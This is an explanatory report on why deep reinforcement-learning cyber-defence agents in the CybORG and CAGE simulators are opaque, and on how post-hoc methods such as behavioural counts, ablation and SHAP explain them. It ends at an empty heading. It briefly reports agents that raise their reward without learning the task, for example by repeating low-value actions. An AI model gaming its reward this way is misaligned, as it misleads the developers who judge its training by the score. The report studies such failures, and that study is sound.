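# Explaining deep reinforcement-learning agents that defend computer networks

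## What is a deep reinforcement-learning cyber-defence agent?

A deep reinforcement-learning cyber-defence agent is a program that reads alerts from a computer network and chooses how to respond, such as by cleaning an infected machine or rebuilding it from a safe copy. It learns which responses to choose through training instead of following hand-written rules. It starts out acting more or less at random in a simulated network and plays thousands of rounds against a simulated attacker. After each batch of rounds, it shifts towards the choices that scored well. In this report, the *defender* is the trained agent, and the *operator* is the human analyst who supervises it and may approve, refuse or reverse its actions.

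Security teams already have plenty of software that detects attacks. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Cyber Defence*, exclude ordinary intrusion detection from the field because it raises an alarm but does not respond to the attack. The main argument for automating the response as well is a shortage of staff. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, argue that organisations have too few skilled people for the volume of attacks they face. They also noted that nobody was yet using such agents in practice.

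Research on these agents is done mostly in simulators. The best known is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, which Maxwell Standen and colleagues introduced in *CybORG* (2021) and which takes its name from "gym", a term for a practice environment for learning agents. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has built four public competitions on it, the CAGE Challenges. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge*, the first opened in August 2021 and the second ran from April to July 2022. The second became a standard test, and Le and Stadler counted more than 35 methods for it in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025).

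### The network in CAGE Challenge 2

The simulated network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The User subnet holds five ordinary machines, User0 to User4. The Enterprise subnet holds three servers and the defender's own machine. The Operational subnet holds three hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running. Firewalls stop the user machines from connecting straight to the Operational subnet, so an attacker has to go through an Enterprise server first. (Le and Stadler count 11 hosts, perhaps because the defender's machine and User0 play no ordinary part in the game.)

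The attacker begins every episode with full control of User0, and the defender can never evict it from there. It spreads in a fixed sequence: it discovers the hosts on a subnet, scans one for services, exploits a service to get in, and escalates to root access (full administrative control). On the operational server, it then disrupts the service. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account, describes three scripted attackers. B-line has the network's layout built in and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has no map and takes over each subnet in full before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a quiet network alone.

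### Learning from reward

At each time step the defender receives an *observation*, a summary of what the network's sensors report. It takes one *action*. The simulator then returns a *reward*, a single number that scores how things stand. The *policy* is the function that turns what the defender has observed into a choice of action, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy $\pi$ that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

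$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just under 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. The sum matters because an action that lowers the reward now can be the right one if it prevents larger losses later.

The word "deep" means that the policy is a neural network. One of the defenders trained for CAGE 2 in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has three hidden layers, of 256, 256 and 52 units. It takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each available action. Le and Stadler estimate that the game has around $10^{39}$ possible states, too many for a table listing the best action in each. A neural network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

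Researchers model the task as a *partially observable* Markov decision process because the defender sees only traces of the true state. In Le and Stadler's model, each host sends one of six signals. If the detection system misses an exploit, the host sends the same signal as it would for a scan. An attacker who moves from user access to root access triggers no alert, and the defender can discover the change only by inspecting that host. The simulator also includes ordinary users, whose harmless activity adds noise.

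Detection seems to fail fairly rarely. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) presents a corrected version of the challenge, and its developer guide, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, puts the chance of detecting most exploits at 95%. A brute-force attack on a remote login is always detected, and it is the only way into the operational server, so a break-in there is always reported. Some other exploits are missed, and the attacker's step up to root access raises no alert, so Oesch and colleagues' statement that the defender has perfect visibility by default is too strong. Emerson and colleagues also found faults in the original code that reduced the detection rate on certain hosts.

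In principle, a defender does best by keeping a *belief*, a probability for every possible state given everything observed so far, and acting on it. Le and Stadler approximate the belief with a sample of candidate states, and their defender beat CARDIFF, the top method on the CAGE 2 leaderboard. Foley and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. Their defender identifies the attacker from the last four steps, then switches to a policy trained against that attacker.

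### Proximal policy optimisation

The usual training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the first six entries in Kiely and colleagues' results all used. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps. A second neural network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and an action's *advantage* is what it earned minus that estimate. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on these changes. With the common setting of 0.2, once a positive-advantage action has become 20% more probable than it was under the old policy, the training objective no longer favours raising its probability further on that batch, so one lucky run cannot change the policy much.

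Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) report in *Ask the Expert* that their plain PPO defender averaged about −90 per 100-step episode against B-line after 100,000 steps of training, and −21.5 after 300,000, where zero is a perfect score. Training on this scale, with a reset to a known starting state before every episode, is not feasible on a working network.

### One turn of the game

Suppose B-line has root access on User0 and User1 and has just gained ordinary user access to Enterprise1 by exploiting a service on it. The simulator detects the exploit.

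CybORG's raw output is a set of nested dictionaries and lists, according to the CAGE Challenge tutorial page *1 Observations*. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for the host User1: three connections from a single remote address to local port 22, the host's operating system, and an unsigned file called escalate.exe in a temporary folder. Such records vary in length, but a standard neural network needs an input of constant size, so code between the simulator and the defender reduces each host's record to two labels. *Activity* can be None, Scan or Exploit, and *Compromised* can be No, Unknown, User or Privileged. The code assigns these labels using crude rules. More than two connections with only one local port open counts as an exploit, while more than two connections with two ports open counts as a scan.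 A malicious file sets *Compromised* to Privileged.

Each label then becomes two binary digits, which makes four per host and 52 for the whole network. The result is the *flat observation*, a fixed-length list that always presents the hosts in the same order and doesn't record which machines can reach which others. Foley and colleagues, Sandoval and colleagues, and the developer guide agree on the length or on the four digits per host that produce it, but they differ on how the digits encode the labels.

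| What happened on the host | Coding in Sandoval and colleagues | Coding in the guide on Ecosyste.ms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing detected | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Scan detected | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Exploit detected last turn, user access | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Exploit detected earlier, user access | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Defender has just tried Remove | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

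The digits 0, 0, 1, 1 stand for root access in the first scheme and for an older exploit in the second, so anyone translating a defender's input back into words has to know which scheme produced it.

In Sandoval and colleagues' coding, Enterprise1 is third in the order, and positions 9 to 12 hold its values: 1, 1, 0, 1. Positions 37 to 40 hold User1's values, 0, 0, 0, 1, which mean user access. The attacker actually has root access on User1, but no inspection has revealed it.

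The defender now picks one of 145 actions. Two of them, Sleep and Monitor, apply to the network as a whole. The other 143 are 11 kinds of action on each of the 13 hosts: Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight types of decoy. (Kiely and colleagues list eight decoys but elsewhere speak of seven. Only eight gives 145.)

*Analyse* inspects one host closely, without changing it, and shows whether the attacker is there and whether it has root access. *Remove* kills the malicious processes, but works only while the attacker has user access. *Restore* returns the host to a known good state, which evicts even an attacker with root access. It carries a fixed penalty and also wipes any decoys on the host. A *decoy* is a fake service. An attacker that tries to exploit it fails and sets off an alert. Kiely and colleagues note that a decoy takes one step to set up and usually takes the attacker at least two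 steps to get past. Not every host supports every decoy. Enterprise1 supports only one of the eight types, according to Emerson and colleagues' tables.

While the defender acts, B-line makes its own next move, which is to escalate to root on Enterprise1. Kiely and colleagues give the reward for the turn as

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - c - 10\,i$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root, $s$ the number of servers, $c$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $i$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The "−1" excuses the defender for User0.

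If the defender chose Analyse, the escalation succeeds. The attacker now has root on two ordinary hosts and one server, and the reward is −0.1 − 1 = −1.1. If the defender chose Restore, the server is clean again, but restoring it carries a penalty of 1, so the reward is also −1.1. The difference appears on the next turn. If nothing else changes, the reward is then −0.1 after Restore, but −1.1 after Analyse, whether the defender restores the server on that turn or leaves the attacker in place. The two-turn total is therefore −1.2 for Restore and −2.2 for Analyse, and PPO has to discover such differences by trial.

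Remove is harder to judge because published accounts of the timing conflict. In Le and Stadler's model, the defender moves first, so Remove evicts the attacker before it can escalate, and the defender loses only 0.1 that turn. According to the developer guide, the two moves happen at once and escalation takes precedence over Remove, so the attacker keeps root and the defender receives −1.1. The original code added to the confusion by reporting every Remove as a success.

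Accounts of the reward also differ slightly. Kiely and colleagues penalise only root access, whereas Le and Stadler's model penalises user access as well. Emerson and colleagues found that only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty in the original code. None of them disputes the large penalty of 10 for each turn of disruption on the operational server, which equals the penalty for ten restorations.

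The competition organisers ran each defender against each attacker for 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes of each pairing. Against Meander over 100 steps, the best entry's average score was between −16.8 and −16.4, and the weakest entry's was between −69.3 and −66.5 (95% confidence intervals).

### How CAGE Challenge 4 differs

CAGE Challenge 4, which opened in February 2024, has five defenders instead of one. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, four of them guard one network segment each, and the fifth guards the three segments of a headquarters. A contractor's network, where the attacker starts, has no defender. Each defender receives alerts only from its own part of the network, and some can exchange eight-bit messages.

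The number of hosts varies from episode to episode, with up to 16 in a segment. Actions take time: Analyse takes two steps, Remove three and Restore five. Defenders can also block or allow traffic between segments. The penalties depend largely on whether simulated users can work, so a defender that cuts off a segment too readily is penalised, and the penalty for failure rises to 10 in whichever segment is running a mission. The observation is still a flat list, of 92 numbers for a defender with one segment and 210 for the headquarters, but it now includes which segments the firewalls block. It is an open question how much can be learned from a score in this game, and *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits both the benchmark and the results tables that researchers have built on it.

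### Graphs and language models

Three other technologies come up repeatedly in work on explaining these defenders.

A *graph neural network* is a neural network that operates on a graph, which is a set of nodes and the links between them, such as hosts and their connections. Each layer updates every node's list of numbers using messages from its neighbours, so the result for one host depends on the hosts around it. Because the same operation applies at every node, one trained model can run on graphs of different sizes.

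A *knowledge graph* stores typed facts, each linking two things by a named relation. For example, a server *runs* a program, the program *has* a weakness, and an update *fixes* the weakness. Because facts about the same thing share a node, a query can follow a chain of facts from an alert on a server to the weakness behind it, and then to a countermeasure.

A *large language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Because it takes in and produces text, it can turn a list of alerts into a paragraph or choose an action itself. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had language models choose actions in CAGE 4. A team of language models took about 104 times as long to play as a team of trained policies.

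## In what sense are these agents black boxes, and why does it matter?

Even the people who build trained defenders call them black boxes. Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, write that their earlier defender, DeepStage, makes effective decisions but doesn't explain them in a way people can interpret. They argue that human analysts need evidence to validate actions such as isolating a machine, revoking a user's credentials or blocking traffic, because these actions can disrupt an organisation's work. The problem may soon affect important networks. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans to have autonomous agents defend government systems and critical infrastructure.

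The complaint that these agents are black boxes combines three claims. The first is that nobody can interpret the neural network that chooses the actions. The second is that the network's input leaves out how the machines connect and what the logs and alerts mean. The third is that the operator receives an action without a reason. These problems have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

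### Nobody can read the weights

In the paper that presented their CAGE 2 defenders, Foley and colleagues wrote that the neural networks behind such agents' policies are "not readily understandable by humans".

Size is not the reason. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in a joint report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute, counted the parameters of the defender that won CAGE 2. It had 20,938 in all, spread over four small networks, while the Go-playing program AlphaGo had 8.2 million. The largest of the four has 62 inputs, 64 hidden units and 36 outputs, which gives

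$$(62 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 36 + 36) = 6{,}372$$

Anyone could print those 6,372 numbers and check the arithmetic by hand, but the numbers don't correspond to anything a defender would talk about. Each hidden unit mixes all 62 inputs in its own proportions, and every action's score depends on all 64 hidden units, so no single weight represents a rule such as "restore a server once the attacker has root".

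Companies can add a different kind of opacity by keeping their products secret. A British government expert raised this secrecy with Lohn and colleagues as a problem for trust. Techniques for analysing neural networks will not solve it.

### The input leaves out what a reason would need

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, object that reinforcement learning "compresses semantics" in logs and alerts into short numeric data. One alert they reproduce identifies the ransomware Cryptodefence and lists the outside address that the infected server is contacting. CybORG's two labels per host can't record either detail. Gao and colleagues worry mainly about the manual work of building such encodings and about losing information that would help in choosing a response. But the loss also limits explanation, because a true account of the policy's choice can't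 mention the ransomware if the policy never received its name.

The missing connections matter in the same way. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) argue in *SENTINEL-RL* that it is nearly impossible to decide which machine to quarantine without studying the pattern of logins around it. Isolating a machine may cut the attacker off or only push them onto another route.

A defender trained on one fixed network can learn some of its layout. Because the order of the hosts never changes, training can make the policy respond more strongly to an alert on a host that is on the path to the operational server. The layout is then stored in the weights, where nobody can read it, and it may be wrong once the network changes. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) addresses the problem of changing networks by adding topological extensions that let one defender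 guard segments of different shapes and sizes without retraining.

### No reason reaches the operator

The consultancy Frazer-Nash led the work on defence concepts in the British Ministry of Defence's research programme on Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD). The consultancy's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) lists "black box models" among the main challenges and raises the question of how well humans can understand an AI system's decisions. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues describe a "trust deficit" between operators and AI agents.

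These agents are black boxes partly because of a fault in the software around the policy. Even if a defender followed three readable rules, the software could still show its operator only the resulting command.

### One isolated server

Suppose an attacker steals a password from a workstation, logs in to a file server and starts an unsigned program there. The file server has a connection to the payroll database. The defending agent isolates the file server in the middle of the working day, and the operator's screen shows only "Isolate: file server".

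Engineers could replace the neural network with a short decision tree. The defender might then isolate the file server if the server's digits for "exploit" and "user access" are both 1. Anyone can follow that rule, but it can't refer to the stolen password or the payroll database, because neither appears in the flat observation. The screen also shows only the command until somebody builds a display for the rule.

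They could instead keep the neural network and feed it a graph of logins, processes and connections. The policy may then be responding to the path from the workstation to the payroll database, but nobody can tell by looking at the weights, and the operator still gets no reason for its actions. For example, DeepStage works from provenance graphs, which record how processes, files and connections caused or used one another, and Phan and Bauschert still call it a black box. DeepXplain adds explanations to DeepStage, but *DeepFaith* (2026), a later paper from the same group, describes those explanations as "machine-centric" and not directly suited to communicating with analysts.

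A language model could also write an explanation for the operator, saying that the defender isolated the server because a stolen password had opened a path to payroll. But if the policy worked from the flat observation, this can't be why it chose to isolate the server. The facts the explanation cites may all be correct, and may even make a good argument for isolation, without describing how the policy made its choice.

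Gao and colleagues replace the trained policy with a language model that takes the logs directly as input. This preserves the meaning of the alerts, but their model has 14 billion parameters, about 670,000 times as many as the agent that won CAGE 2.

### What an operator may want to know

An operator looking at the isolated server could reasonably ask several things:

- *Why this action?* The answer picks out the parts of the input that made isolation more probable. It might be that the exploit alert on the file server counted for far more than the scan before it.
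- *Why not another action?* The input stays the same and the answer compares two actions. Killing the malicious program would have kept the server running, but it fails if the attacker already has root access.
- *What would change the choice?* Now the input varies. The answer is the smallest change to the observation that would have led to a different action.
- *How sure is the defender?*

The question about changing the choice has an exact form. If $o$ is the observation and $d$ counts the entries in which two observations differ, the answer is

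$$o^{*} = \arg\min_{o'} d(o, o') \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid o') \neq \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid o)$$

Suppose an operator learns that, without the exploit alert, the defender would only have inspected the server. If the operator knows that the alert came from a planned security test, they can reconnect the server at once. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods for answering "why" and "why not" with causal models require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to complex environments.

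Sureness looks easy to measure, since the policy already outputs a probability for every action. The usual summary is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \ln \pi(a \mid o)$$

which is about 0.69 when the policy is split evenly between two actions and about 0.06 when it puts 99% on one of them. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system, SENTINEL-RL, hands a case to a human when the entropy crosses a threshold. However, entropy measures how firmly training has settled on an action, which is different from the chance that the server is really infected. A policy can put 99% on one action in a situation unlike anything it met in training.

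Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to stop threats and another to be cautious, then measure how much the two disagree. They combine that measure with the quality of the explanation and the amount of evidence into a score, and decisions with a low score go to a human.

Before any of this, operators may also need to know what happened, when, where and how. According to Frazer-Nash, one ARCD project set out to explain why a team of defenders had acted, but had to widen its scope considerably because users needed these basic facts first. Another project investigated what a policy "perceives" of its environment and found only a partial answer.

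### Developers, operators and auditors

Developers, as well as operators, need explanations, because they want to know whether training has worked. Goel and colleagues, who study simulated attackers, note that developers normally see only reward curves and success rates. An agent can raise its reward by repeating low-value connection attempts that don't advance the attack, and its reward curve will still look good. ARCD found a similar problem with defenders. One of its projects built a tool that identified agents whose average reward was rising even though they weren't learning to complete their task. Explanations for developers can be slow and full of mathematics.

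An operator in the middle of an incident needs a quick explanation in terms of machines and attacks. The ARCD team that worked on explaining defenders concluded that explanations must be timely and suited to the user's role. It also found that they matter more when the user disagrees with the defender's action.

Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts and drew up separate requirements for auditability, directability and observability. To be auditable, a system must archive its decisions and the rationale for them, so that reviewers can check whether its actions were lawful and proportionate. To be directable, it must let operators redirect or stop it. To be observable, it must give them enough data for an accurate, current picture of the network. A stop button makes a system more directable but doesn't explain its decisions. Auditors work after the event and have more time than operators,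 so a log can satisfy them even if it is far too long to read during an attack. If the log keeps the agent's full observation, an auditor can run the same version of the policy on it and check whether it produces the same action.

In *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, Revell (2023) warns evaluators to judge the defender and its explanations separately. A clear and accurate explanation of a bad decision is still a good explanation, and may be the most useful kind.

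### The case for testing, limits and easy reversal

A reader could accept everything above and still think explanation is the wrong priority. An organisation needs to know how often the defender is wrong and how much damage it can do, and there are more direct ways to find out than reading its reasons. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025), from the company that led testing in ARCD, calls robust test and evaluation "essential" for adopting such agents.

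Vallabhaneni and colleagues report that security chiefs consistently raise five concerns before they authorise an autonomous agent: the cost of false alarms, whether they can reverse its actions, whether they can test a response safely beforehand, compliance with audits, and when a human must step in. Explanation is not one of the five, though the paper doesn't state how many security chiefs they spoke to. SENTINEL-RL has a safeguard for each concern. The policy can't give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. A simulated copy of the network checks whether a proposed response would break something, for example by quarantining the only DNS server, the machine that translates names into network addresses. Every proposed action comes with a script to undo it, and each new version of the policy must pass a test on recorded attacks before release.

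Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that explaining a decision after the fact does nothing to prevent a bad one. Their system learns a causal model from past data and turns it into a map of permitted steps, so the defender can't take a disruptive action before completing the required stages of investigation. On recorded attacks on internet-connected devices, it had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods.

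Readability can also limit performance. Frazer-Nash describes an ARCD project that built an explainable model for spotting malicious insiders, using synthetic records of 2,000 employees. The model and its interface worked, but the model was poor at identifying malicious behaviour. The team thought that improving it would require more complex processing, which would probably make it harder to explain.

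Official guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) also warns against automated actions without adequate safeguards. The NCSC expects agents to be most useful for repetitive, low-risk tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

This is a strong case, and it seems right for actions that disrupt little and are easy to undo. It is weaker for actions like isolating a server. Lohn and colleagues say that perfect test coverage is impossible, and that defenders at this early stage struggle when the attacker's tactics or the simulated network change slightly. The tests of SENTINEL-RL also used recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory. On eight days of data held back from training, 91% of the events it flagged were real attacks, and it found 87% of all attacks. Those are good results for detection, but a recording can't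 show what would have happened if the defender had isolated a machine.

Restricting a defender's actions doesn't stop it from choosing badly among the actions it can still take. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a learned model sets the restrictions, so someone has to check that model too.

A more basic difficulty with reversal is that someone must decide when to use it. An undo script makes it easy to reconnect the file server, but if the defender was right to isolate it, reconnecting it lets the attacker back in. The script doesn't help an operator tell whether the defender was right. The simulated copy of the network doesn't help much either, because it predicts what isolation would break, not whether the server is compromised.

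Vallabhaneni and colleagues seem to recognise this in practice, since they class disconnecting a host as a high-stakes, irreversible action that needs human approval. A language model writes an account of the case to help the analyst decide. Writing it takes 3.78 of the 6.33 seconds between the first sign of trouble and the finished recommendation.

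## What can be learned by studying a trained agent from outside?

After training, a defender's policy is a fixed function that anyone with a copy can run as often as they like. They can replay thousands of attacks and count how often the defender takes each action, or change one number in its input and see whether it still picks the same action. Explanations made this way are called *post-hoc*. They don't change how the policy is trained, so they don't reduce its performance.

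Most post-hoc methods take one of three forms. *Feature importance* scores each part of the observation by how much it affects the choice of action. A *behavioural summary* describes what the policy does over many episodes. *Imitation*, or distillation, trains a second, readable model, often a decision tree, to make the same choices. Goel and colleagues list two further groups: causal and counterfactual methods, which work out what would have happened under a different action, and diagnostics that infer behaviour from the reward. Any of these explanations can be *local*, covering one decision, or *global*, covering the whole policy. An operator deciding whether to reconnect a server needs a local explanation, while a developer looking for recurring mistakes usually wants a global one.

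### Counting what two defenders did

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied two open-source defenders from the CAGE 2 competition: Cardiffuni, which won, and Mindrake, which came third. They reran the full set of test episodes with each defender.

The competition's script records only the actions and the final score, which isn't enough to tell whether an action achieved anything. Claypoole and colleagues changed it to save the simulator's true record of the 12 exposed hosts before each of the defender's moves. They then modelled each host as a separate state machine with a few states, such as "attacker has user access". When the attacker and the defender act on different hosts in the same step, any change on a host has only one possible cause.

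Both defenders generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. Against the Sleep attacker, they chose Sleep at nearly every step and scored zero, the best possible score. Cardiffuni narrowly beat Mindrake against the other two attackers. When there was no new break-in to deal with, Mindrake usually set up a decoy, while Cardiffuni usually tried Remove.

Almost all of Cardiffuni's Remove actions were useless. Remove works only on a host where the attacker has user access. About 56% of the agent's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% were Removes on such a host, or about one Remove in 215. The agent probably overused Remove because CAGE 2 doesn't penalize a useless one, so training didn't discourage it. In CAGE 4, where Remove takes three steps, the same behavior would waste a lot of time.

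The defenders' use of Restore also looks wasteful, but they may have learned it correctly. Between 65% and 70% of Restores went to hosts where the attacker had only user access, and Claypoole and colleagues conclude that Remove would have worked just as well without the penalty. They assume that the defender moves first, which is disputed. If escalation takes effect before Remove, as the developer guide says, only Restore works reliably against an attacker who is about to escalate. Counting Restores can't settle this, but rerunning the same steps with Remove could.

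The decoy results show how easily a pooled count can mislead. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly, though this often led to more exploits that gave user access. The total number of successful exploits went up and down as the number of decoys on a host rose, rather than falling steadily as one would expect. For Mindrake, splitting the data by subnet explained nearly all of this. Most exploits in the User subnet hit hosts with no decoys. Exploits in the Enterprise subnet never hit a host without decoys, and by the time Meander got there the hosts typically had two or more. The pooled chart had therefore mixed the effect of decoys with where and when the attacks took place. For Cardiffuni, the split explained little, and the pattern instead followed how many hosts had each number of decoys.

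The attackers also wasted moves, which partly explains the defenders' quick clearing times. Roughly 40% of the attackers' scans for services went to hosts they had already scanned, and 40% to 45% of their attempts to escalate privileges were on hosts where they already had privileged access.

A summary of an attacker can also improve a defender directly. Foley and colleagues recorded each attacker's actions, their outcomes and the resulting changes of state, and drew them as diagrams. They used the diagrams to derive a one-line rule for telling B-line from Meander: if the attacker scans two different hosts within four steps, it is Meander. The rule identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. The neural network previously used for this task recognised B-line 76.8% of the time and never recognised Meander. A rule like this works only while the attackers follow their scripts.

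In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders in a more realistic setting, a network of 37 virtual machines under automated attack for two hours. The defenders could power off a machine or cut it off from other subnets. The team found a weakness by recording the attacker's damage separately from the defender's disruption, and by running the tests with and without simulated office workers. Adding the workers barely changed the damage that the best trained defender suffered from the more focused of two attack strategies (1,673 without them, 1,655 with them), but it raised the defender's disruption from 1,541 to 4,157, because the defender reacted to false alarms set off by ordinary work. Doing nothing would have led to a combined total of 2,883 for damage and disruption.

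### Watching a policy form

Goel and colleagues studied attacking agents. Their method isn't strictly post-hoc, because they collected evidence during training. They trained the agents in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of company networks, on networks of 12 to 500 machines. Their explanations have two levels. The strategic level divides an attack into phases, with the boundary where the attacker holds half the network. The tactical level tracks how strongly the policy prefers each action as training goes on.

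The tactical level produced the more useful finding. A PPO attacker on the 500-machine network explored widely for 18 episodes. Between episodes 19 and 25, the entropy of its policy fell almost to zero while its reward was still improving. The reward collapsed only afterwards. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, its preferred action was always to connect to a Git service, which stores program code. A developer watching only the reward would have noticed the problem late. This result comes from one algorithm on one network, but monitoring entropy for such a warning takes almost no computation.

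In a separate test, a scripted defender disabled the exploit the attacker used most, partway through training. The attacker's prediction error, the gap between the value it predicted and the value its experience then implied, rose about sevenfold, but its reward dipped only briefly.

Goel and colleagues write that the approach extends naturally to defenders, but they didn't train any. Developers can take the same measurements for a defender, since they can plot a PPO defender's entropy and a simulator always records how much of the network the attacker holds. The plots are harder to interpret, though. An attacker that repeats one action is probably stuck, but a defender on a quiet network should repeat Sleep. Cardiffuni's agent, which won the competition, produced a stream of Removes that would look like the same kind of failure.

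### Hiding part of the input

Behavioural counts don't reveal which parts of the observation led to an action. *Ablation* tests this by hiding something and running the policy again.

Take the turn described earlier, in which B-line has just exploited Enterprise1 and the host's four digits are 1, 1, 0, 1. A real policy has 145 actions and thousands of weights. A made-up one with three actions is enough to show the arithmetic. Let $x$ be 1 if the first two digits report an exploit, and $y$ be 1 if the last two report user access. The policy scores the actions as

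$$z_{\text{Restore}} = -1 + 2x + 2y, \qquad z_{\text{Analyse}} = 1, \qquad z_{\text{Decoy}} = 0$$

and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(z)$ by the sum of all three. With $x = y = 1$ the scores are 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probability of Restore is 20.1 / 23.8 = 0.84. Now set the two exploit digits to zero, and then all four.

| Digits for Enterprise1 | Restore | Analyse | Decoy |
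|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 (as observed) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (exploit digits hidden) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (all four hidden) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Hiding the alert halves the probability of Restore, so the alert influences the agent's choice in this situation. The test doesn't show that Restore was the right action or that an attacker was there. It also covers only this observation, and the alert might matter less in others.

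Setting values to zero in the ablation also replaces one sensor report with another, rather than marking it as unknown. In the coding used here, 0, 0, 0, 1 means that the sensors detected an exploit some time ago, and 0, 0, 0, 0 means that they have detected nothing. The result therefore depends on which replacement the tester picks.

Foley and colleagues ran ablations over whole episodes to check that their defenders were defending the network and hadn't found a trick to raise the reward. They hid one type of information at a time: whether the attacker had scanned a host, what access it had, or whether the defender's last action had succeeded. With everything visible, the reward over 100 steps for their defender against Meander averaged −17.71. It fell to −44.70 without the scan information and to −781.23 without the access information.

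The last figure shows that the defender can't work without information about the attacker's access. It doesn't show how much that information affected any one decision, because mistakes build up. One bad action lets the attacker take another host, which changes the next observation, and after dozens of steps the policy may be in situations that never came up in training. A policy that mechanically restored any host whose access digits changed would produce the same collapse, so Foley and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their defenders "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts".

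### When two inputs carry the same news

In the table, hiding the exploit digits lowers the probability of Restore by 0.42. Hiding only the access digits would do the same, since the policy treats $x$ and $y$ alike. The two drops add up to 0.84, but hiding both together lowers the probability by only 0.75. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Foley and colleagues also used, deals with this by averaging an input's effect over every order in which one could reveal the inputs. With two inputs, the score for the exploit digits is

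$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(x) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(x,y) - v(y)] \approx 0.38$$

where $v$ is the probability of Restore when the policy receives only the inputs in brackets. The access digits also score 0.38, and together the two scores account for the whole rise from 0.09 to 0.84.

A second made-up policy gives Restore a score of 3 if the digits indicate *either* an exploit or user access, and −1 otherwise. Hiding only the exploit digits or only the access digits changes nothing, so one-at-a-time ablation would score both at zero, although the choice depends only on them. SHAP avoids that mistake but gives each of them 0.38, the same as for the first policy.

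These two policies have identical SHAP scores, but an operator may need to tell them apart. For example, the operator might know that the exploit alert came from a planned test. Without that alert, the first policy would be evenly split between restoring the server and analysing it, while the second would still restore it.

Inputs like these are common in network defence. A scan normally comes before an exploit, and a successful exploit brings access, so the digits tend to change together. SHAP also has to run the policy on combinations that may have been rare in training, such as an exploit without access. Foley and colleagues' results may include an example of the problem. For one of their defenders against B-line, hiding the scan information did the most damage, yet their SHAP ranking puts access first. Correlation between the two could explain the disagreement, but Foley and colleagues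 didn't test for it.

Testers can hide related inputs together, such as everything about one host or, if the policy takes a graph as input, a link and the machines it connects. They can replace the hidden values with values from a recorded episode in which the host was clean, so that the policy receives only input that could occur in practice. In a simulator, they can also return to the step in question and run the attack from there with and without the alert. Grouping inputs gives a less detailed answer, since it can show that Enterprise1 mattered without showing which alert did. That may be enough for an operator deciding whether to trust a Restore.

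### Neurons and predictions

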